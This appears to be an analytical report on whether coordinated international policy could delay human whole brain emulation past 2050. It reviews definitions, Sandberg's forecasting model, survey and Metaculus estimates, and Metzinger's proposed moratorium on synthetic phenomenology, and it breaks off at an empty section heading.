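# Could coordinated international policy delay human brain emulation past 2050?

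## What is brain emulation, and what would it mean for policy to delay it?

Whole brain emulation, popularly called "uploading", is a proposed technology for running a human brain as a computer program. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, build a software model of its cells and their connections, and run the model, which should behave as the brain itself would. Nobody has done this with a human brain, and existing models of worm and fly brains still leave out much of the biology. Judging whether governments acting together could delay emulation past 2050 requires first deciding what would count as an emulation and what to compare a policy's results with. The answer then depends on neuroscience and politics.

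### Emulation, simulation and AI

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes a distinction between simulation and emulation that researchers still use, though people often use the words interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outward behavior, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior.

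They give a formal version. Take a system whose next state depends on its present state $x$ and its inputs $I$ through a rule $f$, and whose output $O$ depends on its state through a rule $g$:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A second system, with its own rules $F$ and $G$, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs from the same inputs and starting state, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$ under some pairing of the two systems' states, so that the match can't come from a convenient choice of $G$. This test is too strict for brains, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, and a copy that starts very slightly off will drift away from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser test, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The emulation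 would then do something the original might have done.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest recent survey of the field, illustrates the difference with a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) trained on one person's diary. The model will pick up the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to specify the brain that produced it.

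Language models are therefore not emulations. Max Schons, who led the 2025 survey, says in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that they are not even simulations of a brain, because their architecture is so unlike a brain's, but in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) he allows that "in a sense" they are. Either way, they do not copy the brain's structure, as an emulation must. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches humans across most cognitive work, could also be built without any brain-like parts. Its arrival would not in itself mean that emulation had been achieved, though it might well change when that happens.

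Medicine uses "brain digital twins", which are loosely related to emulations. According to *From Brain Models to Executable Digital Twins* (2026), scientists use these models to study how individual brains work, and clinicians use them to predict the effects of interventions. A model can predict a treatment's effect without behaving like the patient in any other way. Anyone drafting a ban on emulation would have to exempt these models.

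### What an emulation needs

An emulation needs a scan, a functional model and enough computing power.

- The scan records the brain's physical structure, above all its connectome, which is a map of all the neurons in a brain and the connections between them.
- The functional model is the set of rules that say how neurons respond to signals and how their connections change over time.
- The computing power has to be enough to hold the whole model in memory and run it.

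Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work slightly differently, treating the recording of live brain activity as a separate part because such recordings are the main way to discover the rules and then check them. Most researchers would add a simulated body and surroundings, so that the brain has something to sense and to move.

Without a functional model, a scan provides only a wiring diagram, which cannot be run as an emulation. Biologists have had the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, with its roughly 300 neurons, since 1986, but still have no faithful emulation of the worm. Building a functional model involves several problems. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo written with the help of an AI model, sorts them by timescale. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and the biophysics of this response is well established. Connections strengthen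 or weaken briefly over a second or so, and more lastingly over minutes to hours. Over days and weeks, the brain grows new connections and prunes old ones. Scientists understand each of these processes less well than the faster one before it.

### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, with participants from computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. They discussed which technologies emulation would require, what the main uncertainties were, and which experiments would reduce them, leaving aside philosophy and social consequences. Sandberg and Bostrom called the result a first draft. They adopted computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that people who describe a technology that does not yet exist should also list their untested assumptions and design tests that could disprove those assumptions.

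One of those assumptions is that engineers can copy a brain without understanding it as a whole. They would need a full inventory of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes, and the brain's behaviour ought to follow from these. How small the parts must be is a separate question, for which the roadmap sets out eleven levels of detail. Level 1 is classic AI, with no neurons. Level 2 treats brain regions as modules, level 3 models average activity, and level 4 models neurons that fire in separate spikes. Level 5 adds the electrical state of the cell membrane, level 6 the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals, and level 7 proteins and gene expression. Levels 8 to 10 range from protein complexes to single molecules, and level 11 is quantum mechanics. The more detailed levels require less theory but vastly more data and computing.

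In an informal poll, most workshop participants chose levels 4 to 6, which they thought would require scanning at 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Two participants hoped that coarser models might be enough, while two others suspected that the first emulations would need the finer detail of level 8 or 9.

All of this assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that above some level of description, the finer details can be ignored. A physicist can model a laser's light accurately without following the atoms, but turbulent fluids don't allow this kind of simplification. If brains resemble turbulent fluids in this respect, emulation is infeasible and there is nothing for policy to delay. The question is still open. Zanichelli and colleagues list the choice of necessary biological detail among the field's central unsolved problems. *Monte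 Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014), a statistical model of arrival dates, centres the required level of detail on the consensus of the 2007 workshop. An informal consensus among people attending a meeting about emulation is weak support for a forecast, but nobody has yet run the experiments that would replace it.

### What would count as success

The roadmap also ranks criteria for success, and it matters a great deal which one is meant. The lowest are a parts list, a complete scan and a database that joins the two, none of which is an emulation. The next is a model that produces basic brain states such as sleep and waking. It is followed by a model with the full range of typical human behaviour and learning, and then by one whose activity resembles a particular person's brain more than anyone else's, with most of that person's memories and skills. The top three,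 which Sandberg and Bostrom decline to analyse, are an emulation that can fill a human social role, one that is conscious, and one that is the same person as the original.

A generic emulation models a typical human brain using data from many brains, while a personal emulation models one particular person, including their memories and character. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many individuals to get enough. The idea of a generic emulation fits only partly with the roadmap, in which Sandberg and Bostrom list a "species generic" emulation as a success but elsewhere say that a model built from general data about a species, and not based on an individual, is not a true emulation. The difference between generic and personal emulations seems to matter less for policy than for philosophy, because a program that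 behaved like a human being would raise most of the same questions whether or not it emulated a particular person.

Learning makes a bigger difference. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes a "frozen" emulation, which has the fast rules but not the slow ones. It could process sights and sounds, and might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not adapt or form new memories. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would last longer and go wrong more subtly, perhaps like a person on long-term medication who is recognisable but has altered moods and habits. The paper interprets most published estimates of feasibility, including those of Zanichelli and colleagues, as being in effect about frozen models. Yet the "minimal brain emulation" that Zanichelli and colleagues define has to include the growth and pruning of connections. A forecaster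 can thus define emulation as including learning but estimate a date for a frozen model, which will naturally be earlier than the date for one that can learn and keep functioning.

As a working definition, the odds in this report are for **a human-scale emulation with human-like behaviour, generic or personal, before 1 January 2050**. "Human-scale" can mean at least 90% of the neurons, or about 77 billion of the human brain's 86 billion, which is the threshold Zanichelli and colleagues use for a "whole brain" model. "Human-like behaviour" includes learning, so a frozen model that breaks down after a few minutes does not qualify, but the emulation need not have been observed for years. It may also run slower than real time. Sandberg's model is of the first emulation to run in real time, and he notes that a project content with a slower one might succeed sooner.

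Size alone doesn't make a simulation an emulation either. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, but Schons explains that they had to extrapolate the wiring from a coarse MRI scan, which leaves out the causal structure that an emulation is supposed to copy.

The definition of the event excludes consciousness and personal identity because there is no agreed test for either. Even people with a stake in the matter disagree about identity. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival, and one respondent dismissed the question with "Identity is as identity does". Some advocates of emulation hold that every copy immediately becomes a distinct person.

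### Delay compared with what?

A policy delays emulation if emulation arrives later than it would have without the policy. Suppose a worldwide ban takes effect in 2035 and no emulation exists in 2050. The ban may have prevented it, or nobody would have achieved it by then anyway. A ban could also delay emulation by five years, from 2044 to 2049, without delaying it past 2050.

The baseline probability is the chance of a human brain emulation before 2050 if governments adopt no policy to slow it. It must account for the possibility that emulation never works. Sandberg, for instance, gives his dates on the condition "if it ever arrives", so anyone using his odds as a baseline must first lower them to reflect that possibility.

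The timing of emulation could also change without any policy to delay it. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats emulation this century as likely unless other forms of AI come first and change the path. An AGI might finish the research quickly, or leave few people wanting an emulation. International coordination can also bring emulation forward. The summary sheet *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that governments, philanthropists and industry form a coalition on the scale of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to build human brain models.

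### Forms of international restraint

Restraint here means any policy meant to slow or stop a line of research, from a condition on a grant to a treaty ban. A moratorium bans an activity for a stated period or until stated conditions are met. International restraint can take several legal forms, which differ mostly in whom they bind and what happens to those who ignore them.

A binding treaty creates legal duties only for the states that ratify it. Those states usually have to pass domestic laws before its rules apply to laboratories or companies. A treaty on emulation might prohibit running a human-scale model, or require governments to license the scanning of whole human brains. It might also provide for inspections.

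A non-binding international recommendation sets out what governments ought to do but does not oblige them to do it. States can agree on one more easily because ignoring it has fewer consequences. It takes effect through the ethics boards, funders and legislators who decide to adopt it. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Neuroscience* (2026) describes American leadership as essential to global norms on ethics and human-subjects research, and non-binding recommendations would be one way to establish such norms.

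With parallel national laws, several countries each prohibit or license the same activity, perhaps after talking to one another, but without adopting a common text. Each country can enforce its own law in its own courts. However, this approach doesn't cover countries that haven't passed such a law, and any legislature can repeal its own law without breaking a promise to the others.

Scientists can also declare a moratorium themselves. It has no legal force and works through reputation, journals and funders. The emulation field is small enough for this to be conceivable, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. But a pledge among those few would not bind a company that hired outsiders. A moratorium also goes further than a petition, because the scientists agree to stop work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reports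 in his newsletter that about 1,337 AI company employees asked the US government to help them pace AI progress, but none had yet stopped work.

The stronger of these forms are less likely to be adopted, so this report uses two measures of effect. The conditional effect is the change in the chance of emulation before 2050 if governments adopt a given policy and keep it in force. The expected effect also accounts for the chance that they never adopt it or that it collapses. A strict treaty could have a large conditional effect and a small expected one. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats a global moratorium on advanced AI similarly, as something that may never come about and, if it does, could break down in any given month. Neither effect can lower the chance of emulation before 2050 by more than the chance without the policy, so if that chance is small, even a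 perfect ban can have only a small effect.

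## How likely is a human emulation before 2050 without restraint?

Very few people have estimated when human emulation will arrive, and their estimates differ widely. In May 2023 Robert McIntyre, of the brain-preservation company Nectome, gave a talk on the potential for uploading a human brain within five years, according to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). In a 2024 survey, the median neuroscientist's date for a 50% chance of human emulation was around 2125. Almost nobody has forecast the exact event considered here, a human-scale emulation with human-like behaviour before 1 January 2050, so most published figures need converting before they can serve as a baseline. The conversions are rough, and the forecasters haven't endorsed them.

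### Sandberg's model

The most explicit forecast is still the one that Sandberg built in 2014. It is a Monte Carlo model, which means that he gave a computer a spread of values for each uncertain input, had it pick values at random many thousands of times, and counted how often each arrival date came out. Each run goes like this:

1. Pick how finely the model must copy the brain. Sandberg centred this on the electrophysiological levels of the 2008 roadmap's scale, with a standard deviation of one level. The level fixes how many neurons, synapses or molecules the computer has to track, and hence the computing power $C$ that it needs.
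2. Pick a budget $B$ for the computer, between 1 million and 1 billion dollars, with each tenfold band equally likely.
3. Pick a computing trend. Sandberg resampled historical data on the price of computing and fitted an S-shaped curve $M(t)$, the computing power that a dollar buys in year $t$. The hardware is ready in the first year when $M(t) \times B \geq C$. On some curves that year never comes.
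4. Pick a year, within three decades of 2014, when researchers move from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort to scan whole brains.
5. Add the time that scanning takes from that year, centred on 10 years with a standard deviation of 10. Sandberg's comparison was the effort to sequence the human genome.
6. Add the time that neuroscientists take, from the same starting year, to turn scans into working models. Sandberg thought this the hardest part to estimate and gave it a standard deviation of 30 years.

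Emulation arrives when the slowest of these is done:

$$T_{\text{emulation}} = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

Sandberg ran this 100,000 times. Among the runs in which emulation arrives at all, 2.4% have it before 2040, 25% by 2053, 50% by 2064 and 75% by 2080. In 20% of all runs it never arrives, because the computing trend levels off too soon. Hardware is the last component to arrive in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. (Some later papers credit the 2064 median to the 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom, but it comes from the 2014 model.)

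Sandberg also projected computing power in other ways, and comparing the results is more informative than the headline date alone. The last column of this table is this report's own calculation, which interpolates between his dates and counts runs that never produce an emulation as failures.

| Computing trend | Never arrives | 25% / 50% / 75% of arrivals by | Chance before 2050, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
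| S-curve, Koh and Magee's data (main run) | 20% | 2053 / 2064 / 2080 | about 15% |
| S-curve, Nordhaus's data | 51% | 2047 / 2059 / 2074 | about 15% |
| Plain exponential | none, in principle | 2101 / 2115 / 2129 | close to zero |

In the main run, emulation arrives in 80% of runs, and about 18% of those arrivals fall before 2050, so the chance of emulation before 2050 is roughly 15%. The economist William Nordhaus's data also give roughly 15%, since emulation arrives in only 49% of runs but about 31% of those arrivals fall before 2050. His data imply faster computing in the near term and a lower ceiling later, so emulation comes either early or never. It's partly luck that these two effects cancel at 2050. The plain exponential follows the slow long-run trend in computing instead of the speed-up after 2000. That change alone reduces the chance of emulation before 2050 to almost zero.

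The order of the bottlenecks also depends on the data. With Nordhaus's data, neuroscience is the last to be cleared in 51% of runs and hardware in only 32%. The order matters for planning restraint because it affects how much warning governments get. If hardware is last, they would have years of warning, during which emulations of small animals work but a human one is still too expensive. If neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could come after a long period of little apparent progress.

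Sandberg called the inputs his "own guesses", and some are very uncertain. His 90% interval for how much computing a dollar buys in 2100 covers a factor of more than $10^{37}$. He also assumed that scans can be turned into models. If brains aren't computable, or if scanning can't pick up the relevant details, emulation will never happen, and he thought nobody could estimate the probability of that. This assumption alone makes the 15% too high by an unknown amount.

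After twelve years, two of Sandberg's inputs look dated, and updating them would shift his forecast in opposite directions. Hardware seems less of an obstacle than he supposed. Schons estimates that about 20,000 graphics processors (the chips that also run modern AI) could simulate a human brain made of the simplest digital neurons, though slowly, because the processors would spend most of their time moving data. He thinks the real shortage is biological data. This doesn't refute Sandberg, whose typical run needs much more detailed neurons, but it suggests that computing power delays emulation in too many of his runs.

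The starting year, however, now suggests a later arrival. Sandberg allowed the industrial scanning effort to begin at any point from 2014, so his early arrivals must depend heavily on early starts. Twelve years of his thirty-year window have passed. The US National Institutes of Health programme that Schons describes aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, which is far from an industrial effort to scan human brains. Rerunning the model today would mean dropping the early starts, but it isn't clear whether this would outweigh the better news about hardware.

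### Working forward from today's tools

Schons instead bases his estimate on what laboratories can do now and what it costs. He expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a larval zebrafish's, within three to eight years of early 2026 if about $100 million is invested. He expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

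Schons calls these budgets and timelines optimistic, and they depend on the small-brain emulation succeeding first. He adds that costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the date for a human emulation could slip by 20 to 50 years, to somewhere between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He gives no probabilities, but this can't be his even-odds date, because he calls it optimistic and mentions decades of possible delay without suggesting it could happen sooner. It is better read as the earliest date he finds plausible, and it falls just before 2050.

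Schons's budget would also be hard to meet, because it assumes that scanning will get much cheaper. He budgets tens of billions of dollars for the whole emulation, but he extrapolates from current prices for microscopes and data storage that the first human connectome alone would cost about 100 billion, even with automated proofreading (correcting the mistakes that software makes when it traces neurons through the images). To map a human brain for 1 billion dollars, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent. Recent projects on small organisms have spent about 100 dollars per neuron, and for rodents the human proofreading alone has cost about 1,000 dollars per neuron. McIntyre, by contrast, told the 2023 workshop that researchers could scan every synapse in a brain within a year for less than 100 million dollars. He and Schons both know the field well, yet their estimates for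 this one step differ by a factor of about a thousand.

The timetable is also tight. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, researchers estimate that a complete map of the mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years. Schons thinks new tools could make it possible in about five. The slower estimate puts the mouse map in the second half of the 2030s or later, leaving little more than a decade to progress to a working model of the human brain, which has about 1,200 times as many neurons. Advanced AI might shorten that work. Schons expects it to help a great deal in places but doubts that the gains will multiply, because much of the work involves handling tissue in sequential steps, at speeds limited by chemistry and physics.

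Even without restraint, somebody would have to fund a human emulation, and nobody has committed tens of billions of dollars to one. At the 2023 workshop of about thirty researchers, the three projects that participants voted most promising received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. These were only seed grants, but they give some idea of the funding gap. The baseline has to include the quite likely future in which governments do nothing to stop emulation and nobody does much to fund it.

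Less formal statements don't narrow down the date. In May 2026, the Allen Institute described human emulation as probably a few decades away, which fits 2048 about as well as 2070.

### What forecasters and neuroscientists expect

The public forecasting site Metaculus has collected predictions since 2019 on the question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019). In late 2025, the median answer from 173 forecasters was November 2073, with a displayed range of January 2042 to 2207. This range covers the middle half of the forecast. Metaculus labels the ends of the same kind of range "lower 25%" and "upper 75%" on a related question about the number of people who will be uploaded, *If a whole human brain is successfully emulated by 2100* (2019). The forecasters therefore see a one-in-four chance of an emulation before 2042 and a one-in-four chance that it comes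 after 2207. Spreading the probability evenly between 2042 and the median gives about a 31% chance before 2050, double what Sandberg's runs imply.

The criterion for success is less clear. The title specifies a brain "successfully emulated in full". A companion Metaculus question, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?*, opened in 2016 with a more definite standard, a "viable (functioning, lasting, sane, etc.) emulated human" that runs by direct simulation of the connectome. Forecasters may well apply that standard to the date question too, in which case a frozen model wouldn't count.

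The companion question also helps to explain the early dates. Its 434 forecasters give only a 1% chance that emulation will be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. The two groups of forecasters aren't identical, but that 1% is hard to reconcile with a 25% chance of emulation before 2042 unless AGI comes first in nearly all the scenarios where emulation arrives that early. So the forecast for the 2030s and 2040s seems to depend largely on AI systems doing the research. Readers who doubt that AI could speed up laboratory work that much have reason to discount the forecast heavily.

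There is also little to keep these forecasts honest. Metaculus has scheduled the question to resolve in 2300, and most of the people who entered a date will never learn how well they did unless emulation comes early. (A small play-money market, Manifold's *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, stood at 38%, but with seven traders it is worth almost nothing as evidence. One commenter there, who has published on emulation, said he had become a lot more pessimistic about its arriving before AGI.)

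Neuroscientists are much more doubtful. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. Most had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference, and some were specialists in how brains store memories. The survey asked for the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated a worm, a mouse and a human.

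| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median respondent gave human emulation a 10% chance by 2075, which implies a chance well below 10% before 2050, perhaps 2 to 5%. But only about a tenth of respondents put the chance of ever emulating a human below 10%.

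The survey's one real advantage over Metaculus is that its invitation described it only as a survey on the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasm for uploading can't have drawn in many respondents. Its weakness is its low response rate, 12.1% among the memory specialists and 7.3% among the conference group. It also used a stricter definition than a baseline needs. Zeleznikow-Johnston and his coauthors described a personal emulation of a particular brain, with responses indistinguishable from those of "the biological version on which it was based". If a generic emulation comes first, as Schons expects, the neuroscientists' dates are probably too late for the first human emulation of any kind, although this is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 2073 and 2125.

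### Why "50% by 2050" is the wrong number

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 on the chance that digital minds would exist by various years. The median answers were 4.5% by the end of 2025, 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050, and only 65% by 2100. The question covered digital minds in general, so the 50% would be a mistaken baseline for emulation.

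Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, and restricted the survey to those that could be benefited or harmed at least about as much as a typical human. A conscious chatbot of that kind would count, even though it isn't a brain emulation. In the figure for 2025, respondents gave some chance that digital minds already existed or soon would, which nobody would say of human brain emulations. Some emulations might also not be digital minds, because on some theories of consciousness a program could reproduce human behaviour in full and experience nothing.

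When Caviola and Saad asked what the first digital mind would be, the median probability for a machine learning system was 50%, and for a brain simulation 15%. Multiplying the 15% by the 50% for 2050 would be tempting and also wrong. The 15% covers simulations of animal brains as well as human ones, and it concerns only which kind of system comes first, whereas a human emulation could arrive before 2050 as the second or the hundredth digital mind. What the survey does offer is some of the respondents' reasoning. Several expected whole brain emulation only in the distant future or after AGI, and one pointed to the disappointing record of large brain simulation projects. Caviola and Saad warn, too, that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds likely or important. (They also asked about a moratorium on creating digital minds, which is a separate matter from when such minds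 will arrive.)

### The steps that forecasts leave out

Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argued that emulation depends on a network of prerequisite technologies, and that most forecasts consider only a fraction of them. One of the technologies they ignore may develop slowly and delay everything else, and such a bottleneck can be hard to spot.

A human emulation can't arrive until the last of its requirements is ready. Suppose it needs three things, each with an even chance of being ready by 2050, and that their progress is independent. The chance that all three are ready is $0.5^3$, or one in eight. If a forecaster has overlooked a fourth requirement with the same odds, the true chance is one in sixteen. Independence is an extreme assumption, since a wave of funding or a powerful AI would probably speed up everything at once. If all the requirements became ready at the same time,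 the chance would stay at one half however many there were. Reality is somewhere in between, so leaving out a necessary step still makes a forecast too early.

Sandberg's model is open to this objection, as he partly acknowledges. He put no budget limit on scanning and ignored the price of electricity, although most of his runs need far more energy than a biological brain uses, and a few need more than the world's current electricity production. Another 2014 paper, *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, counts a simulated body and environment among the four essential technologies, but Sandberg's model has no date for these. The paper also names the development of tiny probes for collecting neural data as one of the two most uncertain factors. Sandberg includes that kind of work in a single broad guess about neuroscience, and no one can check whether the guess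 is wide enough to cover it.

Schons does better on this test, because he treats recording live brain activity as a separate requirement and says it won't be possible for whole mammalian brains any time soon. His forecast instead relies on inferring how neurons behave from their structure and molecules in dead tissue, an approach he calls speculative. If it fails, emulation won't be possible by the late 2040s, so it is the closest thing in his account to the bottleneck Alstott warns about. The Metaculus forecasters and the neuroscientists can't be tested this way, because they gave dates without listing the steps.

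Still, Alstott's argument can be pushed too far. A forecaster who multiplies together the odds of overcoming each known obstacle, without allowing for ways around them, will be too pessimistic. In 2023, for example, human proofreading appeared to make a mouse connectome hopelessly expensive, with estimates of 7 to 21 billion dollars for that step alone. Within a few years, better AI tracing software and a way of labelling neurons in distinct colours, which makes them easier to tell apart, had changed the outlook.

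### Why the forecasts differ, and a baseline

Some of the disagreement is only about definitions, such as whether the emulation has to be personal or able to learn. Differences like these can move forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two sound nearly the same. Even when the definition is fixed, framing the question differently can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. Brain emulation has fewer forecasters and a vaguer target, so there is no reason to expect its forecasts to be any more stable.

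But people who agree on the definition would still disagree about AI, and this is probably their biggest difference when forecasting dates before 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s. If those estimates are right, AI systems would have a decade or more to work on emulation before 2050. People who expect AI to do most of the research will find the Metaculus odds reasonable, while those who think, like Schons, that tissue and microscopes limit the speed of progress will give odds closer to the neuroscientists'.

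The conversions give a few per cent for the neuroscientists, about 15% for two of Sandberg's three runs and about 31% for Metaculus. The neuroscientists' figure is probably too low, because they had a personal emulation in mind. Sandberg's should be lower because he left out some steps, the early starts didn't happen and emulation may be impossible, but cheaper hardware and AI should raise it somewhat. The Metaculus figure depends on an assumption about AI that may be right, but little in the history of neuroscience supports it yet.

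**A reasonable baseline is a 5 to 25% chance of a human emulation before 2050, with about 12% as a working figure.** This estimate combines published dates, which are evidence of what people believe, with arithmetic interpolation and adjustments based on judgement, so another careful reader of the same forecasts could settle on 8% or 18%. The upper part of the range mostly represents futures in which advanced AI takes over much of the work.

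The first useful test will be whether someone accurately emulates a fly or a larval zebrafish between 2029 and 2034, as Schons's timetable predicts. The median neuroscientist doesn't expect even a worm emulation until about 2045. If neither a fly nor a zebrafish has been emulated by the mid-2030s, Schons's late-2040s date for a human emulation becomes hard to defend, and the baseline should drop towards 5% or below unless AI has by then changed how the laboratories work.

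## Who wants emulation delayed, who wants it sooner, and why?

Few people campaign for or against human brain emulation by name. Those who would delay it mostly worry about artificial consciousness, or about AI in general, and the bans they propose would also cover emulation. Those who want it sooner include neuroscientists hoping for better models of the brain, people who hope to survive the death of their bodies, and some AI safety researchers who think an emulated human would be easier to trust than other kinds of AI. These groups often have different stages of the work in mind, so a policy that addresses one worry may not address another.

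### Metzinger's case for a ban until 2050

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger has made the most explicit proposal for delay. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, called for a worldwide ban on research that could produce "synthetic phenomenology", which means conscious experience in an artificial system. He fears an explosion of suffering. In his view evolution caused the first one, by producing vast numbers of animals that can suffer, and conscious machines could cause a second, because they might one day far outnumber human beings. His argument goes like this:

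1. Nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering without very good reasons, especially if the increase could be dramatic and irreversible.
2. Scientists have no good theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that applies to hardware other than brains. The risk of an explosion of artificial suffering is therefore incalculable at present.
3. It is unethical to run incalculable risks of this size.
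4. So there should be a global ban until 2050 on all research that directly aims at synthetic phenomenology, or that indirectly and knowingly risks it.

Metzinger pairs the ban with a duty to fund research on artificial suffering, and the results could end the ban before 2050 or extend it. He doesn't derive 2050 from any forecast. He ends by demanding a moratorium until 2050 "or until we know what we are doing".

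The second premise is hard to dispute, since there was still no widely accepted theory of consciousness when Metzinger returned to the subject in *Applied ethics* (2025). The first premise is more controversial than it looks, because Metzinger assumes that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Someone who gives them equal weight will also count the good lives that a ban would prevent. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed disagreed about whether the lives of digital minds would be good or bad overall, but leaned slightly towards good.

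I would expect most of the trouble to come from the third premise, though.

If emulation might save lives or make AI safer, delaying it also carries risks that nobody can calculate, so a rule against incalculable risks doesn't help in deciding whether to delay. Metzinger's best answer is that governments can lift a ban, but nobody can undo the suffering of a large population of minds. That is a reasonable argument for waiting, provided the ban is temporary.

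Metzinger also admits that his plan's research to explain suffering might produce the first artificial suffering, and that the results could help someone who wanted to cause it on purpose.

### Does the ban cover emulation?

Metzinger would ban research that "knowingly risks" consciousness on "post-biotic carrier systems". He never mentions brain emulation, but a computer running a model of a brain is presumably one of those systems. The ban would apply even to a team that said it was aiming only at a medical model, unless its members sincerely believed that computers can't be conscious. A workable law would need a trigger that doesn't depend on what researchers believe, such as the number of neurons in the model.

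It is less clear how the ban would apply to earlier stages of the work. Mapping a connectome would probably remain legal, because slicing and imaging dead tissue creates no experiences, although a strict regulator could argue that it "indirectly" risks creating them. Running an emulated mouse would probably be illegal, because Metzinger thinks scientists can reasonably infer that many animals are conscious. The ban could therefore take effect at the mouse stage, which Schons places in the 2030s, well before anyone tried to emulate a human.

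In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) takes a more permissive approach to the same uncertainty. He considers the moral status of animal emulations unsettled and proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. This suggests something like the rules for laboratory animals, under which research continues but researchers must justify the harm. According to *Can software suffer?* (2014), a news report on his article, human emulations raise further questions, including what it means to end or revive one and what status its copies have.

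Metzinger's worry also fits emulation better than any other technology. He argues that a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a conscious model of itself, has some states it wants to end, and experiences those states as immediately real, with no way to step back from them. He doesn't claim that these four conditions are enough. A chatbot may well meet none of them, but a faithful emulation of a human brain would reproduce whatever processes give people the last three. The main remaining doubt is therefore whether a computer can be conscious at all.

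Metzinger hopes that engineers might eventually design conscious AI that can't suffer, for example by leaving out the sense of self. That wouldn't work for emulation, because a model without a sense of self would no longer behave like the brain it was supposed to copy.

### Krzanowski's objection

Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, replies that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error. A category error attributes to something a property that things of its kind can't have, such as calling the number two blue. Krzanowski thinks talk of conscious machines is a similar mistake. He says Metzinger starts from humans and animals, which exist and suffer, moves on to imaginary conscious machines, and ends with real future machines, assuming each time that the capacity to suffer carries over. Krzanowski doesn't object to this as philosophical speculation,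 but he doesn't think it can justify banning anything.

Part of the objection rests on a misreading of Metzinger, who says that a conscious system can't suffer if it lacks any one of the other three conditions. Krzanowski attributes to him the claim that any conscious system will suffer. Metzinger's argument for caution requires only a real possibility that some artificial systems would suffer.

Reasoning about things that don't exist yet isn't a category error either. Engineers assess a reactor's safety before they build it. A category error is a claim that makes no sense, such as "the number two is blue", but "this emulation is in pain" makes sense even if it is false. It would be a category error only if consciousness had to be biological, and Krzanowski doesn't argue for that. He lists emulations alongside disk drives and smartphones, as though any resemblance to a human mind were equally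 fanciful in each case, but engineers would design an emulation to resemble a human mind and would test whether it did. They couldn't test whether an emulation that behaved like a person also had feelings, so Krzanowski has a reason to doubt that emulations would be conscious, but he hasn't found a mistake in Metzinger's logic.

A better objection, close to his, is that a risk nobody can calculate might be zero, and governments can't ban everything that might conceivably be terrible. They need some positive reason to take this risk more seriously than others. Expert opinion gives them some reason in the case of emulation. Caviola and Saad's participants gave a median probability of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, and thought brain simulations were the type most likely to be capable of experience. Opinions from a group with a special interest in digital minds are not strong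 evidence, but they are a reason to treat the risk as more than a logical possibility.

Salazar, who reviewed an earlier draft of Krzanowski's paper, found its argument compelling. Edwards, another reviewer, agreed with Krzanowski that Metzinger's case was muddled but didn't think Krzanowski had argued enough to justify publication. Krzanowski accepts Metzinger's proposal as a general warning against uncontrolled AI development.

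### What the digital minds experts said

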